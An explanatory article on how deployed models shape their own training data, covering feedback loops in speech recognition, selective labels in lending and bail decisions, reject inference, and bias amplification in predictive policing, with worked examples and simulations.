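# Feedback Loops Between Biased Predictions and Training Data

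## How a deployed model comes to shape its own training data

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer derives from examples, called training data. Each example pairs features, the facts available when the prediction is made, with a label, the recorded answer. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income and debts, and the label "repaid" or "defaulted". For a speech recogniser, the features come from a sound recording, and the label is a transcript. During training, the computer adjusts the rule until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average. An organisation then deploys the model by running new cases through it and acting on the predictions.

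Most deployed models eventually need replacing because customers, streets and vocabulary change. Developers train the new version on data that include records gathered while the old one was in use, and the old one may have influenced those records. For example, a bank knows how its recent borrowers behaved, but the old model's scores helped determine who got a loan and at what interest rate. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data that developers use to train or test a later version.

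Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. A rain-forecasting model can take in new measurements every morning for decades without creating one, because its forecasts change neither the rain nor when someone reads the gauge. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback loops using dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how systems change over time. In the paper's terms, a system that adds every new case to its training set regardless of the decision has a memory, but the retraining does not create a feedback loop.

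Their account breaks the cycle into steps. A person from the population comes forward. The decision depends on an attribute nobody can observe directly, such as the person's ability to repay a loan, so the organisation measures features that stand in for it. The model uses these features to make a prediction, and a decision rule, often a simple cut-off, turns the prediction into an action. Later, someone records the outcome, and the features and outcome can become part of the next round's training data. The decision can in turn affect almost any of these steps.

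### A speech recogniser that loses its users

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) uses a speech recogniser as its motivating example. Training minimises the average error over all recordings. Speakers with a minority accent supply few of these, so the model with the lowest average error may serve them badly. Some of them stop using the product. The next version then learns from an even smaller share of their speech and may do worse still for those who stayed. The company may find this hard to notice, because average accuracy among the remaining users can rise as the worst-served people leave.

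Hashimoto and colleagues turn the story into a short equation:

λₖ(next round) = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the number of users in group k, Rₖ is the average error they experience, ν is the fraction who stay (it falls as the error rises), and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The next training set draws on each group in proportion to its number of users.

One of their toy cases shows how a small imbalance can upset a fair arrangement. Half the users have the value −1 and half have +1. The model must give everyone the same number, and each user's error is the squared distance between that number and their value. The best number is 0, which is equally bad for both groups. Suppose the fraction of each group that stays is e^(−error), and that by chance the −1 group now makes up 51% of users. The best number is then −0.02. The error falls to 0.960 for the larger group and rises to 1.040 for the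 smaller one, so 38.3% of the larger group and 35.3% of the smaller one stay. After the usual equal intake of newcomers, the larger group makes up about 51.1% of users. Its lead grows by about a tenth each round while the lead is small.

That example starts out fair. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that equal treatment is unstable if a small change in the groups' shares of users shifts their errors enough, and those errors drive away enough users. In another of their simulations, the model starts with similar, high accuracy for two groups of 1,000 users. Random fluctuations then upset this balance, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remains.

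The accuracy gap also exists outside simulations. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. It compared a standard accent with the worst-served accent in each dataset and found average gaps of 9 to 26 percentage points in word error rate (roughly, mistakes per hundred words). The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two datasets. For some minority accents, a newer system did much worse than an older one, in one case by 65 points. Voice assistants that answer aloud show a milder gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) put spoken comprehension questions to two commercial systems, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, and found that their accuracy was 5.7 and 4.8 points lower for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones.

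None of that establishes a loop. The 16 recognisers came from eight organisations, so a newer system was usually not a retrained version of the one before it. Metzger and colleagues also offer a different explanation, that developers seldom check for accent gaps. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports took accent diversity into account. Without such checks, a gap can persist for years even if no users leave.

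*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects at four sites in the United States. When asked how they cope when a voice system fails to recognise them, 49.8% ticked "stop using technology". Among the 25 participants in Tucson, most of them Native American, the figure was 80%. These were volunteers who reported using voice technology regularly, so for many of them stopping may have meant stopping for the day. In Atlanta, 58.1% of participants said they change the way they speak, and one Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. This may matter as much for the training data as people leaving, because users who stay but disguise their accent also keep it out of the data for the next version.

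Hashimoto and colleagues studied retention using text instead of speech. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets containing different proportions of African-American English, had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with them, and asked each worker whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to estimate the retention curve. They simulated the later rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much.

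The last link, from missing speakers to a worse model, depends on what the developer does. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Amazon researchers Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used data from a large-scale voice assistant to narrow the gap between the best- and worst-served groups of speakers without lowering overall accuracy, partly by giving under-represented groups extra weight in training. Three-quarters of Liang and Wassink's respondents said they would donate voice samples. Every link in the loop looks plausible and the last one looks avoidable, but none of these studies follows a single product as speakers leave, the model is retrained and the gap widens.

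### What "bias" refers to

Bias here means a systematic error in data or predictions, usually one that is larger for some groups than for others. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two hypothetical engineers to show that different kinds of bias need different remedies. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that underrates female job candidates. He also collects more examples of women, but this changes nothing because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

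The smile detector suffered from *representation bias*, meaning that its sample contained too few cases of some kind for the model to learn them well. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China. The hiring model suffered from *measurement bias*, which arises when a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters, such as arrests for crimes. Suresh and Guttag also describe *historical bias*, where the sample is complete and the measurements are right but the world they record is unjust. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. The word "error" doesn't quite fit this case, because the objection is to the inequality itself and to a system that perpetuates it.

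A small sample from one group does not always do harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports experiments with artificial data in which randomly removing members of one group had no effect on fairness until the group had almost vanished. Removing them selectively, according to a trait that mattered for the prediction, did produce disparities. But in these experiments the same rule linked features to outcomes in both groups, so a model could learn about one from the other. This is harder with accents because the same word sounds different from one group to the next, so losing recordings does harm even if the speakers who leave are a random sample of their group.

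### Five loops, three routes

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which step of the cycle the decision alters, and match each type of loop to the form of bias it can affect.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Badly served speakers drop a voice assistant | Representation |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
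| Feature | The measurements fed to the model | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The event under prediction | A high interest rate makes default likelier | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only on loans it made | Representation |

A single decision can have several of these effects at once. Refusing a loan keeps the applicant's repayment record out of the data, may hurt their finances, and may discourage their neighbours from applying. People can also respond deliberately, for example by opening extra credit lines to look better on paper, which changes their recorded features but not their ability to repay.

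The table is useful for diagnosis, but the research falls more naturally into three routes by which predictions affect the next training set. The first is which cases get recorded. It includes the sampling and model loops, along with loan refusals that leave no outcome to record and police patrols that find crime where they look for it. The second is what happens to those cases because of the prediction, which covers the individual and outcome loops and most of the feature loop. The third is who or what supplies the label. Pagan and colleagues mostly have in mind outcomes that the world provides, such as a repayment or a click. A photograph of a street has no such outcome, so a person or a model has to mark where the pedestrians are. If a model does it, its labels are called pseudo-labels, and its mistakes can enter the next training set as correct answers.

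### Reinforcing, balancing and stable loops

Engineers call feedback *reinforcing* if it enlarges the effect of a disturbance and *balancing* if it damps it. The older names, positive and negative, are confusing because some writers on fairness use "negative" to mean harmful. The retention loop in the toy example above is reinforcing because it makes a small lead grow. A thermostat is balancing because it turns on the heating when the room cools, which warms the room up again. It will also hold the room at the wrong temperature if it is set wrong.

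A little arithmetic makes the same point about bias. Let g be the gap in error between two groups, and suppose each round of retraining carries over a fraction k of the old gap and adds a fresh amount c:

g(next round) = k · g + c

With k = ½ and c = 2, a gap that starts at 0 grows to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. A gap that starts at 10 shrinks to 7, then 5.5, and also settles at 4. The loop is stable in both cases, but it settles at a biased value. An auditor could therefore report that feedback creates bias or that it reduces bias, depending on the starting gap. If k is greater than 1, as in the toy example, where it is about 1.1, the gap keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it. Real systems are seldom this linear, and Pagan and colleagues point out that a reinforcing loop can level off once some quantity saturates, while a balancing one can still oscillate.

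*Amplification* means that the gap grows from one round of retraining to the next, while *persistence* means only that the gap remains, so they require different evidence. The accent gaps that Metzger and colleagues measured fluctuated over four years but remained, which is evidence of persistence.

Pagan and colleagues tested their five loops on a simulated recommender, a system that decides whether to show users a particular item. In the sampling version, the platform has 1,000 users, 496 in one group and 504 in the other, and the first group is on average more interested in the item. Users who do not get the recommendation leave, and a newcomer replaces each of them. The chance that the newcomer belongs to a given group equals that group's current share of users, on the assumption that people attract others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the second group has fallen to 89 users and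 remains at that level, presumably because nearly everyone still on the platform gets the recommendation and so has no reason to leave. The groups were almost equal in size at the start, so the loop created the under-representation rather than amplifying an existing one. The figure of 89 follows from the assumptions about interest, departure and recruitment, so the simulation shows that such a loop can produce this result but not how common the result is.

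In the feature version of the simulation, the feedback loop reduces the bias. Both groups are equally interested, but the platform's initial measurements understate the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform updates its measurements with what it learns about users' likes from each round of recommendations, and after 50,000 steps the understatement has almost disappeared. This correction works because the new information in the simulation is accurate for everyone. If the platform also under-recorded the second group's clicks, the same updates would lead to a wrong estimate.

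## When a decision determines which outcomes are recorded

A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have turned up in court. In both cases the record contains the decision but not the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. Labels are selective when the record contains outcomes only for cases that received one particular decision. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes how this makes a new system difficult to test, because the test data come from the system it would replace.

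Let x be an applicant's recorded features, d the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and y what happens if the bank lends (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The bank knows x and d for every applicant, but y only when d = 1. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as the product of y and d. A zero can then mean either a default or a refusal, so an analyst who drops the column for d will count every refused applicant as a defaulter.

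The bank would like to know P(y = 1 | x), the chance that an applicant with features x repays. Its records only let it estimate P(y = 1 | x, d = 1), the chance among the applicants it approved. If it approves a share a of the applicants with those features, then

P(y = 1 | x) = a · P(y = 1 | x, d = 1) + (1 − a) · P(y = 1 | x, d = 0)

and the bank has no data on the last probability. Say it approves 60% of applicants with a certain profile, and 90% of those repay. That accounts for 54% of everyone with the profile. The refused 40% might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the true rate lies somewhere between 54% and 94%. Another million loans on the same terms would pin down the 90% and leave that range as wide as before. A model's average error has the same problem. As *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston and colleagues, 2021) notes, selectively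 labelled data do not determine it for the whole population without further assumptions.

### A lender with two wrong estimates

Suppose a bank sorts its applicants into two groups and lends to a group if it estimates that at least 70% of the group's members repay. It starts with 100 old repayment records for each group. In group A, 80 of the 100 repaid, which overstates the true repayment rate of 60% by 20 percentage points. In group B, 60 repaid, which understates the true rate of 80% by the same amount.

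The bank lends to the next 100 applicants from group A, and 60 of them repay. Its estimate of the group's repayment rate drops to 140 out of 200, or 70%, which is just high enough for another 100 loans. Sixty of those are repaid as well, the estimate drops to 200 out of 300, or 67%, and the bank stops lending to the group. Group B gets no loans, so its record still consists of the original 100 cases and its estimate stays at 60%. After two rounds of retraining, the bank is turning everybody away, including group B, which would have been profitable to lend to, and nothing in its records indicates a problem.

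The correction for group A also stopped early, at 67% instead of 60%, but the remaining error is harmless because the estimate is on the correct side of the threshold. The error for group B stays at 20 points in every round.

This can happen even if the bank starts without prejudice. If many groups all truly repay at 80% and the bank makes ten trial loans to each, about 12% of the groups will have six or fewer repayments by luck alone, and the bank will shut them out. Among groups that truly repay at 60%, about 38% will have seven or more repayments and get loans they should not, but the bank will keep lending to them and discover its mistake. The initial errors therefore run in both directions, but the ones that last are mostly wrongful refusals. With 100 trial loans instead of ten, the chance of wrongly shutting out an 80% group falls below 1%, so the groups the bank knows least about are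 the most likely to stay wrongly shut out.

A lender can discover that it wrongly approved an applicant when the loan defaults, but it can't discover a wrongful refusal the same way because it never observes whether the refused applicant would have repaid. In practice, models seldom refuse everyone in a group, and a few approvals can be enough to start correcting an estimate. How much the lender can conclude from those approvals depends on how it chose the applicants.

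### When approved applicants can stand in for refused ones

A model fitted to approved applicants can also be accurate for refused ones if two conditions hold. First, the recorded features x must explain the decision, so that among applicants with the same x, those who got loans are no better or worse risks than those who did not. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. Second, applicants with every combination of features must have some real chance of approval, which is called *overlap*. The approved applicants with a given x are then a representative sample of everyone with that x, and the unknown term in the equation above equals the known one.

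The two conditions often conflict in practice. A lender that lets a scorecard (a credit-scoring model) make every decision almost automatically satisfies the first, because nothing outside x affects the decision. But if the scorecard has a strict cut-off, nobody below it gets a loan, and overlap fails completely. The lender then has to extrapolate from applicants above the cut-off to those below it, for whom it has no outcome data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the choice of model matters a good deal here. A logistic regression extends a smooth curve past the edge of the data, which works if the curve has the right shape. Models built from decision trees can't extrapolate at all. If risk rises steadily as scores fall, a tree model will assign an applicant far below the cut-off roughly the same risk as one just above it.

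When loan officers make exceptions to the scorecard, they restore some overlap between approved and refused applicants, but they also use information that the file lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom the scorecard approved but an officer turned down because of a county court judgment for debt. If the judgment isn't among the recorded features, the refused applicants are worse risks than approved applicants with the same recorded features, and a model fitted to the approved applicants will underestimate the risk of the refused ones.

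The same mechanism can make a model favor a group that the human decision-makers were biased against. Suppose loan officers require extra reassurance at interview before lending to members of one group. Those they approve will be unusually safe borrowers, so a model trained only on the recorded features and repayments will overrate the group. If the officers instead refuse members of the group at random, out of dislike, the approved ones remain a fair sample and the model's estimate will be right, provided there are enough of them. A biased decision-maker therefore doesn't always pass the bias on to the model, and when that does happen, the direction of the model's bias isn't obvious.

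Applicants' choices also affect which outcomes are recorded. A lender sees a default only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms (Rambachan and colleagues, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022). If the safest applicants take better offers elsewhere, those who stay are riskier than their features suggest.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

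Judges differ in how many defendants they release on bail, which offers a partial way round the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called *contraction* that uses this variation. For example, two judges might receive similar caseloads of 100 defendants, as roughly happens where courts assign cases by rota. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 80. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the ten it rates most dangerous are hypothetically jailed. That leaves 80 people whose outcomes are all recorded. If fewer of them missed court or reoffended than among the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done, and it still works if judges act on information missing from the file, such as a defendant's demeanour.

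Contraction can test a model that jails more people than the most lenient judge, but not one that releases people whom that judge jailed. It therefore cannot show whether judges are mistaken about defendants whom they would all jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) warns that a model trained on observed outcomes can only extrapolate to these defendants, with no guarantee of being right.

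*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied pretrial release decisions for people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In its policy simulations, a model could cut pretrial misconduct by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without more misconduct. Re-ranking all defendants means releasing some whom the judges had jailed, so the study had to impute their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on the missing-at-random assumption, though comparisons between judges support the finding that the model would improve on their decisions.

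Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Training data from such a court capture these mistakes unevenly. They include misconduct by defendants whom a judge released after wrongly judging them safe, but no outcome for defendants whom a judge jailed after wrongly judging them dangerous.

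### What lenders know about the people they refused

A dataset can have more missing outcomes than recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and refused the other 337,277 applications. Without further assumptions, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89% if the company had lent to everyone. The features are not quite comparable either. For refused applicants, the file gives the amount requested, while for issued loans it gives an amount that the credit department may have reduced. A model could mistake such differences in record-keeping for differences between applicants.

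Very few lenders have checked whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, because checking means lending to people they expect to default. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, checked by approving 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way. According to the paper, the company had historically approved 20 to 40% of applications. If the random sample resembles Monedo's applicants in general, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, so most refusals were correct and roughly one in five was not. The study does not break the wrongful refusals down by sex, age or origin, so it cannot show whether some groups were wrongly refused more often than others.

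The random sample also shows how far a lender can misjudge its own model. Credit analysts often measure a scorecard by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monedo's scorecard achieved 0.80 on the random sample. Estimates based on approved borrowers alone were off by about 0.12 and too optimistic.

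Lenders have tried for decades to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called *reject inference*. Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with ten approaches and tested each on the random sample. The table gives the share of defaulters among the 20 to 40% of applicants whom each scorecard ranked safest.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Defaulters among those ranked safest |
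|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Give each the label that the current model predicts | 24.6% |
| Model the approval decision alongside repayment (Heckman's method) | 23.8% |
| Label only selected cases, in several cautious rounds | 22.1% |

The crude fixes made things worse. Counting every refusal as a default raised losses by a third, and copying the current model's predictions was slightly worse than ignoring refused applicants. The paper's own method, in the last row, discards refused applicants who are too different from approved ones or so similar that they add nothing. Of the remaining applicants, it labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts with high confidence. This saved less than two percentage points, and the paper concludes that reject inference has modest potential.

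Researchers disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract from the University of Edinburgh, describes one camp that attributes any benefit to chance and another that says the practice brings moderate gains. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which also labels refused applicants step by step, found a trade-off on a large real dataset between ordinary predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. The disagreement may come partly from the test data. Kozodoi and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested their methods on approved borrowers, which can't show whether a method is right about refused applicants.

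Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, gives a deeper reason for the disappointing results. Statisticians can sometimes recover missing outcomes with a *shadow variable*, a fact that predicts the outcome but, once the outcome and the other features are known, is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded. Shadow variables are hard to find in lending because a lender trying to pick good borrowers will use any fact that predicts repayment to decide who gets a loan, which disqualifies that fact. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

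*AI-BAAM* (2025) built a scorecard for small Malaysian businesses from the bank statements of approved borrowers and then used it to score 264 refused applicants. None came out as low-risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals rested on genuine credit risk. The scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions, but this doesn't show that they were right, because no refused applicant had a chance to repay. In the lending example above, the bank's model would have supported the refusal of group B in the same way.

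A milder version of this circularity affects a method that otherwise did well at Monedo. To estimate how a new scorecard will perform on all applicants, Kozodoi and colleagues draw random outcomes for the refused ones, using the default probabilities from an earlier scorecard. They compute the performance measure for each of many draws and average the results. This cut the error from 0.12 to about 0.01, because even rough guesses about refused applicants give a better estimate than leaving them out. But the method would not reveal a bias in the earlier scorecard, because the simulated outcomes would contain the same bias.

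### Items that nobody sees and users who leave

Selective labels affect recommender systems on a larger scale than any bank. Users can click only on items that the system displays, and a large catalogue contains far more items than anyone will scroll through. The missing data are also easier to misread, because many systems log clicks and treat the absence of a click as a lack of interest. An item that was never shown then looks the same as one that thousands of people saw and ignored.

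Whether this makes a bias grow depends on the ranking rule. Imagine two songs that each appeal to 10% of listeners. By an accident of timing, the platform has played the first to 1,000 people and the second to 100, so they have 100 likes and 10 likes. A platform that ranks by the share of listeners who liked each song will treat them equally. One that gives out plays in proportion to total likes will keep the ratio at ten to one indefinitely, so the bias persists but doesn't grow. One that favours the leader more strongly, say in proportion to the square of its likes, will give the first song a hundred times as many plays as the second in the next round.

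Pagan and colleagues included a loop of this kind in their simulated recommender. The model started with no useful information and learned only from users it had shown the item to. Its error soon vanished for the group that was more interested on average, because most of that group received the recommendation. The error lasted much longer for the other group but eventually faded, because a few members had scores just high enough to receive the recommendation, and their responses slowly corrected the model. In the lending example, nobody from group B is ever approved, so the error is permanent. A few borderline cases may therefore determine whether an error is corrected slowly or never.

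Platforms can also create such cases with little risk, because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds. A lender can lose the whole sum on a bad loan, but *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) argues that lenders need some exploration too, and it deals mainly with how to limit the losses.

When users leave a service, their own decision stops the record. This is harder to detect than a refusal. LendingClub's files contain a row for each of the 337,277 applications it turned down, with a credit score and a state of residence, but a speech-recognition company has no record of what a departed customer would have said.

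### Does the error grow with retraining?

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender over 500 rounds of applications. In each round, the scorecard approved some artificial applicants and was then retrained on the outcomes of all approvals so far. It improved as data accumulated, but it never performed as well as an otherwise identical scorecard that was also trained on the outcomes of refused applicants. On average, its share of bad loans was six percentage points higher. A lender watching only its own results would have seen the improvement but not this gap.

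*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates this selection using real records from Taiwan, a Chinese lending platform and LendingClub. A bank begins with a random sample of customers. In each round, it draws new applicants, keeps the outcomes of those its model approves, and retrains the model. Over the rounds, wrongly approved borrowers made up a growing share of the cases, and accuracy slipped in nearly every setting. Yet precision (the share of approvals that were right) held steady or rose slightly, and recall (the share of good borrowers whom the model approved) rose. Scarone and Baeza-Yates warn that an outside observer would therefore think the system was improving.

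Much of this pattern could arise without any change in the model. The paper reports that the number of refused cases in the biased data stays fixed after the first round while approvals accumulate. For example, a model might rightly approve 500 of 1,000 initial customers, wrongly approve 200, wrongly refuse 50 and rightly refuse 250. If 700 approved newcomers are then added with the same mix of right and wrong approvals, and refused newcomers are left out, recall rises from 91% to 95%, precision stays at 71%, accuracy falls from 75% to 74%, and wrong approvals grow from 20% to 24% of recorded cases, even though the model makes the same kinds of decision throughout. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a lender's performance figures become more misleading as refusals drop out of them. It is weaker evidence that later applicants get worse treatment, and it does not compare groups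 of borrowers.

When selective labels keep an estimate fixed, its error can still grow if the true rate changes. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* notes that American credit scores have been trending upward, which can leave old cut-offs out of date. If group B's true repayment rate rose from 80% to 85% while the bank went on estimating 60%, the error would widen from 20 points to 25. The bank would not detect the change when it next retrained its model, because it would have no new group B loans to learn from.

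Among these models, the clearest example of a self-reinforcing gap is still Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, in which a minority group shrinks because errors drive its users away. Refusing loans has no comparable effect unless refusals also discourage people from applying. LendingClub's public files, which list both accepted and refused applications from 2007 to 2018, might show whether applications later fell in areas with many refusals. But they would not show whether a drop was due to discouragement, changes in the company's marketing, or applicants finding cheaper loans elsewhere.

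## Predictive policing and the crime data it produces

Police records are selective, much as loan records are. Officers find offences in the places they patrol, and a department has no record of a drug sale that nobody reported and no officer saw. But a burglary victim can phone the police even if the nearest patrol car is miles away. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates *discovered incidents*, which officers come across on patrol, from *reported incidents*, which residents bring to them. A forecast used to assign patrols directly influences discovered incidents but has a much weaker influence on reported ones.

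### From past incidents to patrols

Predictive policing is the use of past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. PredPol, the best-studied system for forecasting places, came from a company of the same name that started in 2012 and later traded as Geolitica. The software divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and estimates a crime rate for each of them before every shift. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the method in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The formula for square n at time t is

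λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's long-run background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. A new incident immediately raises the forecast by θω. The increase fades at rate ω and adds up to θ expected further incidents over time. The idea comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely. Similarly, burglars often return to an area they know.

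If a square has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary doubles the forecast to 0.04. Half of the increase disappears within a week and nearly all of it within a month.

The software then puts the squares with the highest forecasts on a map for patrol officers. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction where each district had 24 such squares per shift, and patrols had instructions to visit them between calls. The formula uses no information about race, income or individuals. It also uses none about patrols, so it cannot distinguish a square with more crime from one where officers look harder for it.

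### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug offences in Oakland, California. Because no city has a complete record of drug use, they estimated it by combining an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics with a 2011 national health survey that asks about drug use. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city. But in the 2010 police records, two clusters of neighbourhoods, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Most residents of these clusters were non-white and had low incomes.

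Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This run involved no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not change the records, so the disparity came from the existing police data.

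In another run, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than in the run without the extra crimes. This is amplification, but its size depends on the 20% they chose, and they measured it as a ratio of predicted crime rates, not as a change in the racial gap.

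PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that such crimes can be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". This is a good defence of the product, but in making it the company also accepted the argument about the data, since a department that trained a model on drug offences would have the problem Lum and Isaac describe.

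Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction probably makes little difference for drugs. A drug sale seldom has a victim who calls the police, so most reports of one likely begin with an officer.

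### A police department as an urn

Ensign and colleagues wanted to know whether such a loop follows from the method or only from Oakland's data. They used a Pólya urn, a standard probability model of processes in which an outcome becomes more likely each time it occurs. In their model, a police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each past crime record, marked A or B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area marked on it and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball with the same mark. The share of A balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ideally, an area with 40% of the crime would get 40% of the patrols.

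The model generously assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate. Suppose that the two areas have equal crime but the urn starts with six A balls and four B balls. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so the next record has a 60% chance of coming from A. The share of A balls then becomes either 7/11 or 6/11, and its expected value is still exactly 60%. Nothing pulls the share back towards 50%. As records accumulate, each new one changes the share less, and the share settles at a value that depends partly on chance.

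The long-run share follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With six and four balls, the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. A department with long records will therefore keep its historical split almost exactly, even though the areas have the same amount of crime. On average, the bias persists but does not grow. If the officer had chosen between the areas by tossing a coin, the records would have shown that they had equal crime.

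PredPol's own algorithm can behave similarly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chapman and colleagues fed the algorithm artificial crimes scattered at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days, but none appeared when the experimenters removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that the rule limiting police to ten regions may have been part of the cause.

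Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If the urn starts half and half, 11 out of every 21 new records, or 52.4%, come from B. That would be the right split, but B's share keeps rising because it is always larger among the new records than among the old ones. With 52.4% of the patrols, for example, B produces 54.8% of the new records. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all patrols end up in B.

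The proof covers only the limit, and convergence can be very slow. In this urn, the number of B records grows roughly as the number of A records raised to the power 1.1. A department that starts with 100 of each would need about 14,000 records in total before the split reached 60:40, and more than three trillion before it reached 90:10. The split widens faster when the difference in crime is larger or when old records are discarded. PredPol trains on a sliding window of recent incidents, which keeps the total small, so each new record shifts the shares more.

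### Adding calls from residents

Most forecasting systems use reported incidents too, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, and let x be A's share of patrols. Give discovered incidents a weight w and reported incidents a weight 1 − w, and assume for now that both match true crime. On an average day, A's record grows by wax + (1 − w)a and B's by wb(1 − x) + (1 − w)b. The split stops changing when A's share of the new records equals its share of patrols:

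x = [wax + (1 − w)a] / [wax + wb(1 − x) + (1 − w)(a + b)]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0

Ensign and colleagues took crime rates from the Oakland study. One randomly chosen area had an estimated 2.36 drug incidents a day, and the area with the most police records had 3.69. With equal weights, w = ½, the equation becomes

0.665x² − 3.69x + 1.18 = 0

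One solution is greater than 1, which is impossible for a share. The other is 0.341, so the quieter area ends up with about 34% of patrols, although it has 39% (2.36/6.05) of the crime. The shortfall depends heavily on the weights.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols in the quieter area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 38.4% |
| 50% | 34.1% |
| 90% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

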